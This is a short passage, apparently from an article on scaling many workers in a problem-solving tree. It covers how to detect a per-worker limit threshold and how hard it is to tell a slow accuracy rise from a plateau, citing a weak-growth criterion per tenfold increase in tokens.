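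An experimenter could look for a threshold by keeping the limit on each worker fixed and adding more workers. Accuracy should level off with some problems still unsolved if the limit is below the threshold, and keep rising if it is above. In practice, it would be hard to tell a slow rise from a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak if a score rises by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By the same rule, a tree whose score rose by half a point between 200 and 2,000 workers would seem to have stopped improving, but it might improve again if one of the next 20,000 workers found a better way to divide the problem.
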